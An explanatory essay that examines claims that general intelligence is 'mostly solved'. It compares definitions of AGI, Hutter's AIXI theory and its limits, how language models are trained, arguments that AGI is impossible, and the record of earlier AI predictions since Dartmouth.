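# Is general intelligence mostly solved? How to judge claims that AGI is close

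## What does the claim that general intelligence is mostly solved mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do, or learn to do, about the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. Its opposite is narrow AI, such as a chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else. A small group of researchers rallied around the term when the field was at a low point in the 1990s. One of them, Ben Goertzel, recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026) that people took anyone who spoke of real thinking machines for "a nutcase". According to Musser, the idea has since guided trillions of dollars of investment, and the meaning of the term has shifted.

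The belief that the hard part is over is older than the term. Since the 1950s AI researchers have said that they understand the core of general intelligence and have only a few parts left to build. People who say that general intelligence is "mostly solved" can mean any of five things:

1. The theory is in hand. Somebody has worked out what general intelligence is, and programmers only have to implement it.
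2. Researchers know the method, and the rest is engineering and scale.
3. A few parts are missing, and the speaker can name them.
4. AGI already exists.
5. AGI will arrive by a given date.

Speakers shift between these claims, which is misleading because evidence for one can be worthless for another. A chart of rising test scores is relevant to whether the present method works, and perhaps to when general intelligence will arrive, but it is no evidence that anyone has a theory of intelligence.

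### Five claims and what would count for or against them

The claim about theory usually starts from a definition. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some 70 definitions of intelligence into one sentence, which *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) quotes: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To get from this definition to the claim that we already have the theory, someone must add that a formal account of the ideal agent exists and that engineers need only approximate it on real computers. A program derived from the theory would be good evidence for this claim if it ran on finite hardware and outperformed systems built without the theory. The success of systems developed independently of the theory would not be good evidence for it.

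The clearest example of the claim about method comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In *Reflections*, a January 2025 post on his blog, he wrote that the company was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Altman was claiming to know how to build AGI, not to have built it, and he was referring to AGI as OpenAI understood it. TIME printed the company's definition beside the quotation and remarked that no definition is universally accepted. The post doesn't explain how to build AGI, and comes closest when it mentions that OpenAI had moved to a "next paradigm" of models capable of complex reasoning. Fast Company Middle East took this to mean o1 and o3, which relied less than their predecessors on sheer quantities of data and computing power during initial training.

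Altman hedged in the same post, writing that there was "still so much we don't know". Later that month, some enthusiasts took teasers from OpenAI's staff as a sign that the company already had AGI, and he told them to lower their expectations (Fortune, 2025).

In engineering, knowing how to build something ordinarily means being able to list the remaining steps and estimate roughly what they will cost. The test is therefore whether progress after January 2025 needed only more of what OpenAI already had (computing power, training problems, better tools) or ideas that nobody had yet. The absence of AGI since then proves little, because the sentence has no date. The post does contain one dated forecast, that in 2025 the first AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change what companies produce. That forecast can be checked, although the word "may" makes it hard to prove wrong.

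Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has made the claim about missing parts. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that current systems still lack consistency, continual learning and long-term planning, according to Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*. This may contradict Altman's claim, though it sounds like a modest version of it, because if one of the parts needs a discovery, nobody yet knows the method. The list may also be incomplete. Researchers could supply every part on it and find that the system still can't do what people can do because other parts are missing.

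The forum post *AGI is Here* (2026) claims that AGI exists. Its author, Gordon, who writes code with AI models every day, listed what he would have required of AGI in 2018: that it can think, plan, achieve goals, and attempt most tasks a human can. In his view, two models released in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, met the requirements for thinking, planning and achieving goals. He granted that their flexibility was open to debate, since they cannot make a peanut butter sandwich, but he attributed this to the equipment around them. He called the result "minimum viable AGI". One reader replied that the models' competence drops steeply outside coding, and another that the post gave no examples.

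Testing models on tasks far from those their developers trained them for would provide evidence on that dispute. But anyone can make the claim true by defining general intelligence loosely enough. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates AGI to the arrival of language models because users can ask them to do an open-ended set of things. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, refuses to call today's systems AGI because he thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to train on the whole Internet first. The two men disagree mainly about what "AGI" should mean, which no experiment will settle.

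Claims that give a date seem the easiest to check, provided that someone fixed in advance what would count as AGI. Elon Musk, for example, said in a December 2025 interview, "I think we'll hit AGI in 2026," as quoted in Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO*. Until the date comes, the available evidence is measured trends, the forecaster's record and any revisions to the forecast. Hassabis gave five to eight years in February 2026 and has since narrowed his forecast to two to three years, Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'*.

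### Three definitions, one system

OpenAI defines AGI in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", a description that doesn't mention work. In April 2026 Altman published new principles for the company, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described as a shift in focus from future AGI to present problems.

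In an interview with Big Technology, Hassabis defined AGI as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". Elsewhere he has included creativity and long-term planning among them. The interviewer had just told him that Altman wished everyone would agree that AGI is under-defined, that the world has already "whooshed by" it, and that the next goal is superintelligence. Hassabis answered "absolutely not" and objected to AGI becoming a marketing term. Within about a year, Altman had gone from saying he knew how to build AGI to wanting to declare it already passed, a shift that a loose definition makes easy.

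In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. AI programs pass the employment test if they can perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform, and the fraction of jobs they can do acceptably measures progress. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces his sample from a job bank, which includes computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that the test was far too difficult. He answered that humans do all of these jobs, so human-level AI must mean being able to do them too. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) records that he later conceded that machines need only be able to take over the jobs, whether or not employers hand them over, because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway,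 as buggy-whip making did.

An imaginary system with no body works only through a computer. It writes software, examines accounts, drafts contracts and proofreads, with little supervision and better than the people who do these jobs now. Its developers fixed its internal settings before release, so it learns nothing lasting from experience. If desk work of this kind makes up more than half of all economically valuable work, the system passes OpenAI's test. It fails Nilsson's test because at least eight of the 22 jobs in his sample need hands, so it could do 14 at most. It also fails Hassabis's test, which concerns cognitive rather than physical abilities, because he counts learning from experience as a cognitive capability.

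Conversely, a machine with every mental ability of an average person, and no more skill, would meet Hassabis's definition but not the one in OpenAI's Charter, which requires it to outperform people.

"General" and "intelligent" refer to two different quantities. *Position* (2023), which proposes "Levels of AGI", rates systems separately by depth (how well they perform) and breadth (over how many kinds of task). A pocket calculator has great depth but no breadth, while early language models, as Agüera y Arcas points out, had great breadth but little depth. Even a system with breadth may fail at new kinds of task. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI" that engineers assemble from the best narrow programs of the day. It would do many things, some of them superbly, but it might carry nothing over from one task to the next. This is why the definition at the head of this section includes the words "or learn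 to do".

### What one sentence leaves open

The meaning of "human-level" depends on which human is the comparison. A median adult, a professional in the relevant field and the best person alive set very different standards, and a one-sentence definition seldom picks one. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, adds that people differ by education, culture and access to tools, and that nobody has fixed how much time or equipment the person and the AI may each use. Humans are not fully general either, since they fail at long sums that any computer can do easily.

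The range of tasks is just as loosely defined. If "any task" has no limits, it includes problems that no algorithm can solve, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop running. Majumdar argues that if someone does set limits, those limits provide all the content of the definition. "Most economically valuable work" is also unclear, because "most" could be measured by hours, wages, or number of occupations.

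Majumdar's remedy is to write the missing choices into the definition. Let $A$ be the system, $B$ its budget of time, computing power and tools, $\Pi(\tau, A; B)$ its score on a task $\tau$, and $\mu$ the mix of tasks, meaning how often each kind comes up. The generality of the system is then its average score over that mix:

$$G_\mu(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\,[\Pi(\tau, A; B)]$$

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the choice of $\mu$. Suppose a system succeeds at 95% of desk tasks and 10% of physical ones, and that 70% overall counts as AGI. If four in five tasks are desk tasks, it scores 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78% and qualifies. If only two in five are, the same system scores 44% and does not qualify.

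An average also doesn't show which tasks a system fails. Dhar and colleagues use nearly the same formula, but point out that two systems can have the same average even if one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other only on trivial ones. Nobody would trust those two systems with the same job, so Dhar and colleagues want evaluators to plot success against difficulty and look at the shape of the curve.

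Majumdar concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot ground a theoretical definition. That may be right, but it is less of an obstacle to judging a claim in practice, because a speaker can state which tasks count and how well the system must do compared with humans. One reader of *AGI is Here* proposed that the system must beat half of the human participants on every task that anyone can define. That rule is strict, since a single failure disqualifies the system, and another reader predicted that people would soon dismiss failures they considered unimportant. Even so, an explicit rule would make clear to both sides what they were arguing about.

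### How a current system is made

Most claims in recent years are about large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, essentially a huge collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers turn it into a working product in stages.

The first stage is pretraining. Developers gather huge amounts of text, and often images and code. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training program compares these probabilities with the piece that actually came next, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to make that piece more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. To predict text well, the network has to learn a good deal of grammar and geography, even though nobody programs in either.

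A pretrained model continues text. To make it carry out tasks, developers train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and a checker scores them, for example by comparing a sum with the known answer, running a program against tests, or applying people's ratings. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make whatever the model did in the successful attempts more likely. This works best where checking is easy and reliable, as in mathematics and code. That is one plausible reason for what Hassabis calls "jagged" intelligence, brilliance in some areas alongside elementary mistakes in others.

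The systems stop learning when training ends. "We train these systems, freeze them and put them out in the world," Hassabis said, as quoted in Business Standard's *Modern systems good but inconsistent* (2026). All users work with the same fixed parameters until the developer releases a new version.

The last component is the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. For example, a user might ask for a repair to a faulty program. The harness sends the model the request and the relevant files, and the model returns a command, such as one to run the tests. The harness runs the command and sends back the output, and the model generates a proposed change. These steps repeat until the tests pass or the budget runs out. The same model can succeed in one harness and fail in another, so a test result measures the model and harness together. Gordon's sandwich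 argument also depends on the distinction between them, because he attributed the failure to the harness rather than the model.

Continual learning comes up so often because of this freezing. It means lasting learning from new experience after deployment, without losing what the model had already learned. A harness can imitate it by saving notes and showing them to the model next time, and some readers of *AGI is Here* thought this was already a weak form of continual learning. Hassabis wants experience to change the model itself, not just the data it is shown, and he told Big Technology that this technique "has not been cracked yet".

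### Terms for tests and forecasts

Scaling means improving a system by adding computing power, data or parameters rather than changing its design. People who think the remaining work on general intelligence is engineering are relying largely on scaling.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. It is saturated when the best systems score so high that researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart. Saturation shows that systems have mastered those tasks, but not how far the mastery extends. Dhar and colleagues compared scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with rankings on LMArena, which reflect which answers people prefer, and found that the better model on one was not necessarily better on the other. Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that people who design exams for humans take for granted that every candidate shares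 the basic features of human intelligence. An examiner who passes a law student can assume that the student also understands ordinary conversation and remembers last week, but would need to test a machine for each of these abilities separately.

Forecasters can take an inside view or an outside view. With an inside view, they reason from the details of the case, such as what the newest model can do, which obstacles remain and how fast the team is clearing them. Altman's sentence of January 2025 reads like an inside view. With an outside view, they set those details aside and look at how similar cases turned out. Their main tool is the base rate, the share of comparable cases in which the outcome occurred. As an invented example, suppose 20 research leaders had announced that they knew how to build a thinking machine within ten years, and two had done it. The base rate would be 10%. A forecaster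 would start there and adjust the estimate only as far as the evidence about the new case justified.

Inside-view forecasts leave out obstacles that nobody has met yet. Outside-view forecasts depend on which past cases the forecaster counts as similar, and there is no rule for choosing them. Engineers extending a technology that already sells have probably kept their promises much more often than AI pioneers have, so the base rate depends on which group the forecaster uses. A forecaster who relies only on past failures will also be wrong the one time the claim is true.

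## Is there a theory of general intelligence that only needs to be programmed?

The best candidate is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent, which he has developed since 2000. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) calls it a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem (the quotation marks are his) and says in the same sentence that it is more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. Whether anyone can program it depends on how much it loses when adapted to run on a real computer.

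### Predicting with every program at once

AIXI builds on Solomonoff induction, a method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 for predicting the next bit in a string from an unknown source. The method takes every computer program that would have printed the string so far and gives a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. This weight is also the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin once for each bit. To predict the next bit, the method compares the total weight of the programs that continue with 0 to the total weight of those that continue with 1. Once the next bit is known, the method discards the programs that got it wrong.

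Suppose the string so far is 010101 and only three programs fit it. The lengths here are invented.

| Program | Length | Weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: print 01 for ever | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 |
| B: print 01 three times, then only 1s | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 1 |
| C: print 01 three times, then 10 for ever | 13 bits | 1/8,192 | 1 |

The weights are in the ratio 8 to 2 to 1, so the probability of a 0 is 8/11, or 73%, and the probability of a 1 is 27%. If a 1 arrives, A drops out. B then has twice the weight of C. Since B continues with another 1 and C with a 0, the probability of a 1 is now 67%.

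The full method does this with infinitely many programs, and it has a strong guarantee. If any program generates the string, the number of wrong predictions has an upper limit that depends on the length of the shortest such program, as Leike and Hutter (2015) recall in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

### From prediction to action

An agent has to act as well as predict. In each cycle it takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) illustrates this with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the coins are the observation and the money is the reward. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, but a player who notices that the coins are biased should switch. AIXI starts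 without knowing the rules of the game, let alone the bias, and chooses its action in cycle $k$ like this:

$$a_k^{*} = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big( \sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i \Big)\, W(h)$$

$$W(h) = \sum_{q \in Q(h)} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $k$ is the present cycle and $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life.
- $a_k$ is an action that the agent could take in cycle $k$, and $a_k^{*}$ is the one it chooses.
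- $e_k$ is what the environment returns in cycle $k$, an observation together with a reward $r_k$.
- $h$ is one complete possible history, with every action, observation and reward from the first cycle to the last.
- $q$ is a program that represents one hypothesis about how the environment works, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits.
- $U$ is the reference machine, a universal computer that can run any program. - $Q(h)$ is the set of programs that, when $U$ runs them, respond to the actions in $h$ with exactly the observations and rewards in $h$.
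- $\arg\max$ picks out the action with the highest value.

The first line is easiest to read from the right. $W(h)$ is Solomonoff's weight for the history $h$, and the bracket is the reward the agent would collect from now on in that history. The alternating sums and maxima work like looking ahead in chess. The agent averages over everything the environment might return, assumes the agent will then choose its best action, and repeats this to the end of its life.

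AIXI needs no separate rule for curiosity. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, explains that an action likely to yield useful information already has a high expected reward, because the agent can use the information later.

The same ingredients give a measure of intelligence:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V_\nu^\pi$$

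Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\nu$ is an environment, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. $V_\nu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\nu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it. $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the Legg-Hutter score. Majumdar wanted anyone who claims generality to state the mix of tasks. This formula's mix includes every computable task and gives the most weight to simple ones. By construction, no agent scores higher than AIXI.

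That mix is open to dispute. An environment that takes 100 more bits to describe gets about $10^{30}$ times less weight, so the practice of law would contribute next to nothing to the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis, as a reason for this particular formula. Legg and Hutter had defended the razor by arguing that people generally consider it rational. That seems a weak basis for a universal measure, though any other weighting would need a defense too.

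### Why nobody can run AIXI

AIXI is incomputable. To apply the formula exactly, a computer would have to determine what every possible program will print, including programs that run forever without printing anything more, and no algorithm can identify all of those. A computer can approximate the answer ever more closely, but brute force is hopeless in practice because there are more programs of 300 bits, the size of about 38 characters of text, than atoms in the observable universe. The universal intelligence measure is also incomputable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from it is "not straightforward".

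A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on its language, which is set by the reference machine $U$. On another machine, programs A, B and C might take 13, 10 and 11 bits, and the probability that 010101 continues with a 0 would fall from 73% to 8%. This does limited damage to prediction, because new data rule out wrong programs and changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. But an agent may never see the data that would rule out the wrong programs.

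Leike and Hutter proved this by constructing a bad machine. They picked an arbitrary policy and designed the machine to give a very high initial weight to the hypothesis that the world is normal while the agent follows that policy, but that any departure brings zero reward forever. An agent that gives the hypothesis this much weight won't depart from the policy while its rewards stay above some small threshold. As long as it conforms, the hypothesis makes the same predictions as the normal one, so no evidence counts against it. If the policy gets only every third bit right in a prediction game, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than the half expected from tossing a coin.

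It follows that AIXI with a badly chosen reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the Legg-Hutter measure. Changing the machine used to define the measure instead can bring any computable policy, including doing nothing, arbitrarily close to the top score. This 2015 result, which AIXI's inventor co-authored, strongly suggests that the reference machine is an adjustable parameter, although an earlier account of the theory, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, described AIXI as "without adjustable parameters".

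Nobody would choose such a perverse machine, but someone then has to define what makes a machine natural. Leike and Hutter discuss an attempt by Markus Müller to derive natural machines from how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Others have suggested accepting only machines that translate easily to and from a standard one, but they would still have to choose the standard machine. An agent can also escape a bad starting point if its designer forces it to explore, but the known scheme makes the agent try things it has good reason to expect will be disastrous.

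AIXI also can't accurately represent itself as part of its world. Its hypotheses are computable environments, and AIXI is not computable, so no hypothesis contains an exact copy of it. The agent can learn that some actions end its rewards, but it can't accurately represent the reason, which is that its own computation takes place in a part of the world that can break. It also can't accurately represent a second AIXI. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory by Meulemans and others addresses both problems by letting the agent reason about environments that contain other universal agents.

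### What an approximation achieved

In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), Veness, Ng and colleagues produced what they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. They changed both halves of the formula. Their agent uses prediction suffix trees instead of all programs. These are simple models that predict the next bit from a limited number of preceding bits, and the agent still gives simpler trees more weight. It also plays out a random sample of possible futures, up to a fixed horizon, instead of considering all of them. The researchers had to make the agent explore occasionally because its horizon was too short to show the benefits of exploring.

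*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) lists nine test domains, including a maze of four cells in a row, rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, noughts and crosses against an opponent who moves at random, a very small form of poker, and a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only part of the board.

A problem called Tiger illustrates the difficulty. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and gold behind the other. The agent loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door and gains 10 if it finds the gold. It can also give up 1 point to listen, which reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. Leaving aside the points spent listening, an agent that listens once and opens the door where it didn't hear the tiger can expect to lose 6.5 points (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100). If it listens twice and hears the tiger in the same place both times, it is right with 97% probability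 and can expect to gain about 6.7 points. The agent starts without knowing any of this and has to learn when listening is worth the lost point.

Hutter reports that the same agent learned noughts and crosses, the small poker game and Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules or any other knowledge of the games. This was a real achievement for a general method in 2012. He thought a variant of the agent's algorithm might learn the hundreds of other arcade games of the 1980s, and that it would be "sensational" if a single algorithm did so.

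Something close to that happened in 2015, when a DeepMind team that included Veness and Legg published a single algorithm that learned dozens of Atari games. It used a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, not suffix trees. So the agent derived from AIXI ran on finite hardware, but it did not outperform systems built without the theory. Outperforming them would have been good evidence for the theory. Genewein and colleagues say that universal AI theory is arguably not the main driver of modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a combustion engine.

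They do see a connection after the fact. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because it can give short codes to whatever it considers likely. In the example above, a 0 would take about 0.46 bits to record and a 1 about 1.87. Language models learn to predict text, so one can see pretraining as a rough approximation of Solomonoff's predictor that improves with scale. On this view, developers only have to add planning, and the present method might bring them much closer to general intelligence. Genewein and colleagues call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". The connection suggests why the method works as well as it does, but not how far it is from human abilities.

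### Must the code be short?

Some people who have no interest in AIXI still expect the program for general intelligence to be small. John Carmack, the programmer behind the games Doom and Quake, founded an AGI company in 2022. He has argued in interviews that the code will be tens of thousands of lines rather than millions, short enough for one person to write, and that only a handful of important ideas are missing.

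He supports this with the size of the human genome. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each takes 2 bits to record because it is one of four possibilities. The instructions for building a human being therefore take up about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Only part of this concerns the brain, which goes on to learn things as different as Mandarin and tax law.

The argument shows that nobody has to write down an adult's knowledge, because a compact set of instructions can produce something that acquires it. But the genome's 775 megabytes would make a large program, about 19 million lines at 40 characters a line. Carmack's estimate of 50,000 lines comes to 2 megabytes, about a four-hundredth of the genome. His estimate therefore also depends on assuming that almost none of the genome matters for learning, which may be true but doesn't follow from the genome's size.

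The genome also depends on a reference machine, as AIXI does. DNA needs a living cell to read it and a womb to grow the result, and physics and chemistry fold the proteins without the genome having to encode how. A programmer who wanted to run the genome on a computer would have to supply all of that. Even then, the output would be a newborn, which needs years of experience and teaching before it can do any of the jobs on Nilsson's list.

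Even if the code is short, that alone wouldn't make it easy to find. Intelligence could have a simple description, as Hutter suggests by pointing out that the formula $z \to z^2 + c$ generates the endlessly detailed pictures known as fractals. But someone who had only the picture would have great trouble working back to the formula. A 2-megabyte program is one of $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible files of that size. Evolution did produce a compact recipe, but it took billions of years. Programmers don't search blindly, but they often can't tell how good an idea is until they have paid for a long training run.

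Short programs for general intelligence already exist if speed doesn't matter. Hutter defined a computable version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, but it is still far too slow to use. The hard part is finding a program that is both general and fast enough to be practical.

The evidence on Carmack's handful of ideas is mixed. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, largely through many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs. However, this trend only covers levels already reached, and going beyond them might still take a few large ideas.

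### Building what nobody understands

In one sense Carmack is already right. Andrej Karpathy's teaching program nanoGPT defines and trains a GPT-2-style model in about 600 lines of code, not counting the large software libraries it calls. Those lines take up perhaps 25 kilobytes. The smallest GPT-2 model has 124 million parameters, which take up about 500 megabytes, or 20,000 times as much as the code.

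People wrote the 600 lines of code, but training produced the 500 megabytes of parameters that contain all the model's abilities. A programmer can read the training code in an afternoon without learning whether the finished model can translate French. Researchers can trace some of what happens among the parameters, but nobody can determine a model's full range of abilities by inspecting them, so developers test the model to find out. In the hand-coded projects of earlier decades, by contrast, people wrote the knowledge in themselves.

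So the claim that "we understand general intelligence" could refer to the training procedure or to the model it produces, and we could understand the procedure well while understanding almost nothing about the model.

Things can be built without a theory of how they work. Engineers ran steam engines for more than a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics, and evolution produced human intelligence without any theory. Genewein and colleagues accept that engineers may build even superintelligence before anyone has unified the theory. The lack of a theory therefore does not prove that AGI is far away.

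Without a theory of general intelligence, it is hard to justify calling the problem "mostly solved". "Mostly" implies that we know how much there is to solve, but without a theory developers can only extrapolate from recent results.

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, concludes that no single advance in architecture can produce AGI. He lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that they belong to different levels of description, none of which reduces to another. His conclusion doesn't follow from the levels alone. An aeroplane has to meet aerodynamic, legal and financial requirements, none of which reduces to another, yet a single design change can help with all three. Bakshi would have to show that no one mechanism could meet several of his constraints at once.

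### The case that no mathematics will do

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go much further and hold that AGI is mathematically impossible. They are materialists and don't appeal to a soul or anything else outside physics. They argue that computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings, and mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes. They conclude that without an adequate model, no amount of computing power will reproduce the system's behaviour.

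The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over many parallel histories. Landgrebe and Smith borrow the economist Ole Peters's example of a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Across many players, average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a single player with $100 who wins once and loses once has $90, and over time almost every player's wealth falls towards zero. They argue that machine learning relies on the future resembling the training data, but that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing situations from a different distribution, so good results in training don't guarantee good results later.

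Landgrebe and Smith answer two theoretical objections. One cites theorems showing that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. They respond that these theorems show only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it, and that they assume a fixed function. This seems correct. The other objection is that the brain is a physical system, and a computer can in principle simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith call the claim about simulation a conjecture, and add that a simulation would need the initial state of some $10^{26}$ particles, which nobody could measure. They say that even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce one history and would not predict an open environment.

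In that last answer, they concede more than they seem to intend. A machine that reproduced one ordinary person's thinking would be an AGI by most definitions, even though ordinary people can't predict an open environment either.

Other parts of the argument are also too weak to justify the word "impossible". The gamble is non-ergodic, yet two lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith grant that the example doesn't carry over to real complex systems, but then non-ergodicity alone can't be the obstacle. AIXI is also a mathematical description of learning in environments that need not be ergodic. It doesn't refute the thesis, because nobody can run it and Leike and Hutter showed how badly it can go wrong. The proofs for the Veness agent do assume ergodic environments, where every mistake is recoverable, so Landgrebe and Smith are right that the guarantees disappear outside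 such environments. But people have no such guarantees either, and Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. If one physical system can do that without a guarantee, the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that another can't.

The main disagreement is whether building an intelligent system requires a model of human intelligence. Evolution produced human intelligence without a model of it, and the developers of language models never wrote a model of the brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a trained network is itself a model, and that training will never produce an adequate one. This is a prediction about what training can achieve, not a theorem, so experiments can provide evidence for or against it.

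Landgrebe and Smith do make such a prediction. They expect tests with constantly renewed material to show that machines cannot handle sequences absent from their training data. Yet they also report that leading models solved roughly 23% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro when it came out in 2025. They describe this coding benchmark as drawing on code that was never public. Similar models scored far higher on an older public benchmark, partly because its problems were easier, but 23% is still well above zero.

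## What happened when earlier researchers said the core was understood?

Researchers have no theory to show how much of the problem remains, so they estimate it from what they have recently got working. They have done so since 1955, and some wrote down their expectations in enough detail for others to check.

### A summer at Dartmouth

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which proposed that ten men should study the subject for two months in 1956. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky were young mathematicians. Their co-authors were Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed IBM's 701 computer, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory.

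The four men could point to some earlier successes. Minsky had built a machine that learned with a network of artificial nerve cells, and computers were already doing long calculations that had once taken skilled people. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, suggest that the men were implicitly taking an outside view, because they were used to handling complex problems by starting with simple models and intelligence looked like another such problem. They also had no reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be much harder for a computer than advanced mathematics.

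They started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They listed seven problem areas, including language, abstraction, self-improvement and creativity. They thought the main obstacle was writing the programs, and that a shortage of computing capacity mattered less. Rochester's 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, or about 9 kilobytes, less than a two-hundredth of the size of the program Carmack expects to be enough.

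They asked for twenty person-months to do all this. They promised only "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems by September, not a thinking machine. They admitted that nobody had stated their idea about language precisely or worked out an example.

The summer produced no joint breakthrough. The most impressive program there was the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had largely developed beforehand. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues judged that all the tasks in the proposal had turned out much harder than claimed and that nobody had completed them. That judgment is now out of date for language, which computers came to use fluently more than 60 years after the workshop.

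One of the seven areas was "neuron nets", the ancestors of today's language models. So the list included the approach that eventually worked, but nobody in 1955 could tell which one it was, and a machine with 9 kilobytes of memory could not have run it at the necessary scale.

### Ten predictions' worth of confidence in four

Simon and Newell made their predictions in a speech that Simon delivered to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He told the audience that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Simon and Newell published the speech as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts.

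He had several programs in mind. The Logic Theorist proved theorems, another program learned to distinguish the letter A from the letter O, a third designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, and the ILLIAC computer in Illinois composed music. He warned that there were still very few successful programs of this kind.

He thought the remaining task was to extend the method to ill-structured problems, where the goal is vague or no reliable procedure exists. His examples included drafting a sick-leave policy and judging the quality of an educational system. He conceded that most executive decisions are closer to this kind. But he and Newell believed they now had the elements of a theory of heuristics, the rules of thumb that let people find solutions without trying every possibility. On that basis they made four predictions for the next ten years.

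The first prediction was that a computer would be world chess champion, if the rules allowed it to compete. A year earlier, a program at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner on a six-by-six board. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that the further progress they expected needed "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. Dreyfus (1965) reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that in 1960 their chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Papert (1968) objected in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that this program had not been fully debugged and that a newer one had since beaten Dreyfus.

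Even so, in 1967 no program was anywhere near winning the championship. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, nearly 40 years after the speech. Sullivan (1997) notes in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* that the match was not for an official title, though most people regarded Kasparov as the best player alive. Deep Blue relied heavily on special hardware that examined some 200 million positions a second. Newell and Simon had hoped to imitate how people select a few promising moves, so Deep Blue's victory was weak evidence for their theory.

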